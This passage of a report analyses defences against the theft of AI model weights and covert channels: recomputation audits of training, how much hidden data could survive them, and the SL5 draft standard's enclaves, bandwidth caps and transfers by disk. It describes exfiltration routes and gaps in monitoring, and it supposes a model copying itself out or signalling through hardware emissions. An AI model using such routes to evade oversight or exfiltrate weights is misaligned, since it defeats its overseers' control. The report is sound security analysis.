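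*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses much tighter tolerances, set separately for each operation in the model by measuring how much results differ between chips. The method added only 0.3% to the time an 8-billion-weight model took to answer. Deliberate attempts to change a model's answers while staying within these tolerances all failed. But a hidden message doesn't have to change any answers, so the tests don't show how much data a thief could fit within the tolerances. The tests also covered only finished models, not training.

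### Getting an exact match

Srivastava and colleagues completely removed the differences between chips. In their method, the trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's results to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences. If a result lies almost halfway between two 32-bit values, two chips may round it in opposite directions, so the trainer logs its rounding choices and the auditor copies them.

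All three chip types then produced identical weights in full training of ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and further training of GPT-2 (117 million). The auditor had to change its own rounding only about 20 to 25 times per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Storage was a bigger problem. Even compressed, the log took at least 91 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 18 MB for GPT-2. Over ResNet-50's 100 passes through its 50,000 training images, this adds up to about 7 TB. Proof-of-learning might require saving GPT-2's complete state at every step, which would take 2.78 GB each time.

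Another approach is to make every chip add in the same order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights this way. They also fixed the order of the training data and the way the machines combine their gradients. Anyone can rerun a step on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor, and should get the same bits. At the speeds they measured, rerunning a step would take about 15 minutes on one H100, the type of chip they trained on.

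Donaghy and colleagues report that their training was about five times slower than ordinary training. That figure leaves out the time their software spent computing a fingerprint of the model's state after every step. With the fingerprints, training was 6.7 times slower. The fivefold figure also compares their 8-bit training with ordinary 16-bit training. When both used 16 bits, theirs was almost nine times slower without fingerprints. They trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, partly because of this slowdown, and their model did worse on standard tests.

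A restricted site could avoid much of the overhead by giving the checker the same chips and software as the trainer. The calculation then only has to give the same result every time on one type of machine. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that fixing the order of additions for this purpose slows matrix multiplication, the main operation in these models, by about 20%. It also describes the system that trained DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, as deterministic from end to end. An outside auditor with different chips would still need one of the methods with higher overhead.

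Badash and colleagues want to avoid slowing the trainer down. They worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and add, then wrote programs that simulate them on an ordinary processor. The programs' results matched the real chips' results in all 100,000 random tests of small matrix multiplications. The simulation is slow, but only the checker has to run it. It doesn't yet cover attention, a central operation in language models, and they haven't tried it on a whole training run.

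Checking a random sample is much less effective for training than for replies. An update that covers 500 steps could include a single falsified step, which a 1% sample would miss 99% of the time. To be sure of an update, the checker has to rerun every step, which roughly doubles the computing needed.

### How much freedom remains

Nobody seems to have published a limit on how much hidden data could survive recomputation of a training update. *GrayShield* (2026) defines a related capacity for stored weights as how much information about a hidden file someone could still extract after a defender has altered the weights to clean them. This definition doesn't involve rerunning the training.

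The counting argument for replies would also apply to weight updates. If the checker would accept any of M different updates, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ M bits. This limit falls to zero if everything is fixed in advance and the checker requires an exact match.

Srivastava and colleagues come close to setting a limit on hidden data when they discuss a trainer who manipulates the rounding log. If n results lie close enough to a rounding boundary, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ models that would all pass the audit. They argue that this is too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor. Sending a message requires less freedom, because the trainer only has to make a choice that the recipient can recognise.

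If n is about 25 per step, as the number of corrections suggests, an update covering 500 steps could carry at most about 12,500 bits. That is enough for a password or a page of text, but not a model. This rough estimate comes from small models and assumes that the auditor copies a rounding choice only after confirming that its own result was near the boundary. In the tests, more aggressive rounding removed the need for corrections, and so the freedom to hide data in them, but training took longer.

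Choices made before training can hide more data than rounding can. The order of 1,000 training examples could encode about 8,500 bits. The trainer might also train several times with different seeds and release only the result that suits it. The site can prevent both by having someone other than the trainer set the order and seed before training starts, and by allowing only one run.

### Private data and malicious code

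A checker who reruns training needs the data, the code and the starting weights. Donaghy and colleagues published all of these, so outsiders can audit their model. A hospital can't publish its records, so its checker has to work inside the site, and the outside recipient has to trust that checker.

A zero-knowledge proof that the trainer ran the right calculation would avoid this, but such proofs are still very slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a model with 10 million weights. Their own method took 6 seconds per step on a similar task, but it lets the auditor see everything.

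Even a perfect match can't rule out code that hides data in the update. If a supplier's program stores patient records in the weights, as in Song and colleagues' attacks, a faithful rerun stores the same records in the same places. The two updates match, so the checker releases the update with the records in it.

Rerunning the training can still catch malicious code that takes its secrets from outside the approved training data. Suppose the program copies a password from the training computer into the weights. If the checker's computer holds only the approved code, data and starting weights, the password won't be there, and the updates will differ. The same check can catch code that copies a stolen model into the weights. An insider could get around this by adding the secret to the training data before approval, so someone has to inspect the data as well as the code.

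## The SL5 draft standard and training across several sites

An attacker who controls the checker's code, records or copy of the model can make any update pass a recomputation test, so the checker needs a secure site. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft that Thiergart and five co-authors published in March 2026, describes how an AI company could protect such a site against the most capable government hackers. Its rules for moving weights between sites may make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

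### Five levels of security

SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from the American research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five levels by the attackers a company could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals looking for easy targets
- SL3: criminal gangs and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by the leading state hackers
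- SL5: the same states' top-priority operations

RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop. It advised starting early on physical bandwidth limits, isolated networks for training, and hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3.

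### The draft and the attacker it assumes

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft, began in March 2025 as a project of a non-profit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the task force's goal as giving American AI companies the option of reaching SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The draft allows six months, and its target for having that option ready is 2028 or 2029.

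The SL5 draft standard is a proposal, version 0.1, that no company has to follow. It adds requirements to a catalogue of security controls that NIST publishes for US government systems, but covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and chips. The acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement.

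Thiergart and her co-authors assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, and may recruit insiders, tamper with equipment before delivery or break into buildings. Thiergart and her co-authors also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leave specific measures against it to later versions.

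The main example is a company whose models do most of its AI research. It earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it can keep the model off the internet and set an egress cap without allowing for text sent to customers.

### Inside a weight enclave

The draft puts a company's most sensitive work on an "SL5 Network" with no outside connections. That network contains weight enclaves, the only places where machines may read the protected models' weights. The models are trained and answer prompts inside these enclaves, each of which occupies a single building.

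Only approved programs can run inside the enclave. Staff must first test and digitally sign each one, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by a model run elsewhere on the SL5 Network, on machines with limited privileges. The enclave's computers sit in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. This is partly because an advanced model might learn to send messages through its hardware's electrical emissions, which would be a covert channel even under Lampson's narrow definition.

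Rule SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", requires hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Companies should set the limit low enough that copying the model would take unacceptably long for a thief, even if nobody noticed the attempt. To stay under the limit, they can summarise results before sending them or leave out the model's written reasoning. They must also test whether data can get out, as often as they think necessary.

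SC-7(10) also calls for traffic analysis and "monitoring for steganography". NIST's original text lists both as possible techniques. Neither document explains how to find a message hidden in weights, or how reliable the monitoring has to be. The draft relies on the bandwidth limit if monitoring fails.

That backstop assumes, as the draft acknowledges, that the protected model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. If it isn't, the draft says only that the company needs "alternative controls". The assumption is reasonable for text but not for weight updates, whose size grows with the model's.

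The draft gives no figure for the limit, so suppose a company sets it low enough that copying out a 1 TB model would take a year. The enclave could then send 2.7 GB a day, or about 32 KB a second.

| What leaves the enclave | Size | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A 10,000-word research plan | 60 KB | 2 seconds |
| An update compressed to 1% of the model's size | 10 GB | 3.7 days |
| A full set of new weights | 1 TB | 1 year |

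Reinforcement learning can produce an update every few minutes, so even the compressed updates would form a backlog almost immediately. A limit high enough to allow one update every six minutes would make the ten-hour theft calculated earlier possible again.

### An update's journey between two enclaves

A second rule, SC-7(21), bans direct network connections between enclaves. Anything too large for the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks.

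Suppose the company has enclaves in two cities, each training a copy of the same model. A chip in the first enclave computes an update and encrypts it before the computer around the chip can read it. If the update fits within the bandwidth limit, it can leave the enclave and cross the wider SL5 Network to the other city. On the way out of the building, it passes through two encryption devices in series, which must come from different manufacturers so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. A chip in the second enclave then decrypts the update.

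The draft makes even this route difficult, because it requires hardened, alarmed conduit for all enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, including encrypted traffic. Elsewhere it describes such conduit as a measure for "nearby connections", and it does not explain how a company would protect a cable between distant cities this way.

A larger update goes onto a disk, which needs to be encrypted so that anyone who finds it can't read the update without the key. RAND's list of past security failures includes a 2017 case in which a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held details of patrols, camera locations and the plans for protecting the Queen.

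The draft also requires "appropriate physical safeguards" for the disks, without specifying them. Companies decide which operations need approval from two people. When an operation involves weights, at least one of the two must hold the highest clearance. But the approvers can't see whether a shipment of encrypted numbers contains anything extra.

The bandwidth limit does not apply to disks. A 100 TB case of disks could hold a hundred copies of the 1 TB model, and the draft does not limit the disks' capacity or require anyone to compare their contents with the expected update. A company could restore some of the limit's protection by using disks only slightly larger than the update and keeping count of them.

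### Training with one exchange a day

Thiergart and her co-authors acknowledge that training across distant sites "may prove infeasible" under these rules. As a "speculative" alternative, they suggest reinforcement learning at several sites that exchange gradients once a day by disk. They give no calculations or experiments to support it.

A 16-bit update for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 takes up 1.34 TB, which fits on one ordinary disk, so the difficulty would be the delay rather than the amount of data. If the disks take six hours to travel and load, and the machines wait for them, the company loses a quarter of its computing time. If the machines keep training, they later have to merge in changes that are six hours out of date.

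The copies would also drift apart during the day. At ten seconds per step, a site takes 8,640 steps in 24 hours, compared with the 500 between exchanges in DiLoCo's main experiment. Reinforcement learning is a better candidate because its steps are slower. At one step every six minutes, about the pace of the live PULSE runs, a site takes only 240 steps a day. That is fewer than DiLoCo's 500, but DiLoCo's result was for learning to predict text. When Miahi and Belilovsky tried infrequent exchanges in reinforcement learning, the exchanges were only eight steps apart.

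Each site would also need its own practice machines. If these were in a different city from the trainer, they would generate answers with weights up to 240 versions old.

The SL5 draft standard invites other ideas for distributed training by disk. It also leaves open whether any long-distance connection can be secure against a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in a row. If none can, disks would be the only way to move large updates.

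### What encryption does not stop

Encryption protects an update from someone who taps the cable or steals the disk, and it lets the recipient detect changes made in transit. It doesn't protect against anything the sender put in the update before encrypting it, or against an attacker who controls the receiving machine.

In the draft, both enclaves belong to the same company and may hold the same model, so smuggling a copy from one to the other helps a thief little unless the second is easier to steal from. A backdoor is a more serious threat because it works even if everyone at the receiving site is honest. The draft requires companies to screen data from outside the company for attempts to corrupt their models, but this apparently would not cover updates from the company's other enclave.

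Encryption also interferes with the required monitoring for steganography. The chips encrypt the update before anything else can read it, so a monitor at the enclave's exit receives only random-looking bits. The monitor would have to examine the update inside the chip or have the decryption key, and having the key would make it another target for theft. The draft does not address this conflict.

The draft standard requires attestation, but it doesn't require a second computer to recompute the update. In attestation, a chip uses a secret key built into its hardware to prove its identity and that it started with approved software. This can catch an unapproved program. But if the approved program itself hides training data in the weights, as Song and colleagues' program did, the proof will still be valid.

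### Missing numbers and combined operations

An appendix to the draft lists the bandwidth limit among the open questions. No single number would suit every company, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and how long the company wants a theft to take. But the draft also gives no method for choosing the limit, so two companies could both claim to follow it even if the weights could be stolen in a week at one and in ten years at the other.

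A bandwidth limit suited to weights also leaves smaller secrets exposed. The draft aims to protect research ideas as well as models, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of those ideas. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, which considers inspectors monitoring someone else's data centre, finds that the defences are much cheaper if they can tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, stealing a 1 TB model would take about 50 years, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take a twentieth of a second.

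The other major gap concerns what the draft calls "composition attacks", in which an attacker runs a series of permitted operations that are individually harmless but together exfiltrate data. Signing each program does not prevent this, because every program in the series has a valid signature. SI-7(15), the rule on signed code, requires companies to prevent such attacks, but the draft also says current systems have no mechanism for doing so.

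The appendix suggests two approaches. The chip could accept operations only in an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Or the company could merge many small operations into one larger program and check that program as a whole. This would not require the chip maker's help, but it would make the software harder to write. According to the appendix, it is unknown whether either approach is practical for training. Training may be an especially hard case because it normally reads private data and writes numbers that depend on that data.

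### Weights that only approved machines can open

Some of the hardware protection that the draft asks for already partly exists. The company OPAQUE has released a system called Weight Custody Manifest that keeps weights encrypted until a machine proves that it meets the owner's conditions. According to Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the machine first asks a separate service for a one-time challenge. Its processors then sign a reply that identifies the hardware and the running program. If everything matches, the service sends a decryption key that only that program can use.

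OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs on an ordinary computer with made-up hardware reports and skips the check of the AI chip. Its 91 tests cover the method's logic, not the security of any real machine.

If a company sends disks between enclaves, binding the weights to approved chips would make a stolen disk useless on other machines. It would not restrict what an approved machine does after unlocking the weights, nor would it reveal data hidden in them. The protection also fails if an attacker extracts a chip's secret keys, because the attacker could then forge convincing proof that a machine is approved. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on chips of this type. The SL5 draft asks for chips that resist such attacks, and notes that the makers of current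 chips do not promise to stop them.

### Responses so far

No AI company seems to have publicly committed to the draft, and no later version seems to have appeared. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart now heads an organisation called Security Level 5 that is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies. These prototypes could show how much the rules slow research, which the draft does not estimate. Anthropic has been measuring this slowdown in its own isolated environments.

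Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, doubts that companies will build such sites alone. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company bears only part of the damage from a theft, and falls behind its competitors if it alone pays for strong security. Nevo proposes government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars, beginning with small pilots that run finished models but do not train large ones. Those pilots would not need to move updates between sites, so they would leave that problem unsolved.

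The US government has not responded to the draft directly, but its agencies are working on related guidance. NIST (2025) is preparing its own additions to the same catalogue of controls, including a set for AI developers. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break their operators' restrictions during training or testing. They include monitoring for unexpected activity and strengthening containment before letting an agent resume work. These practices partly cover the threat of a model acting against the company running it, which the SL5 draft left for later.
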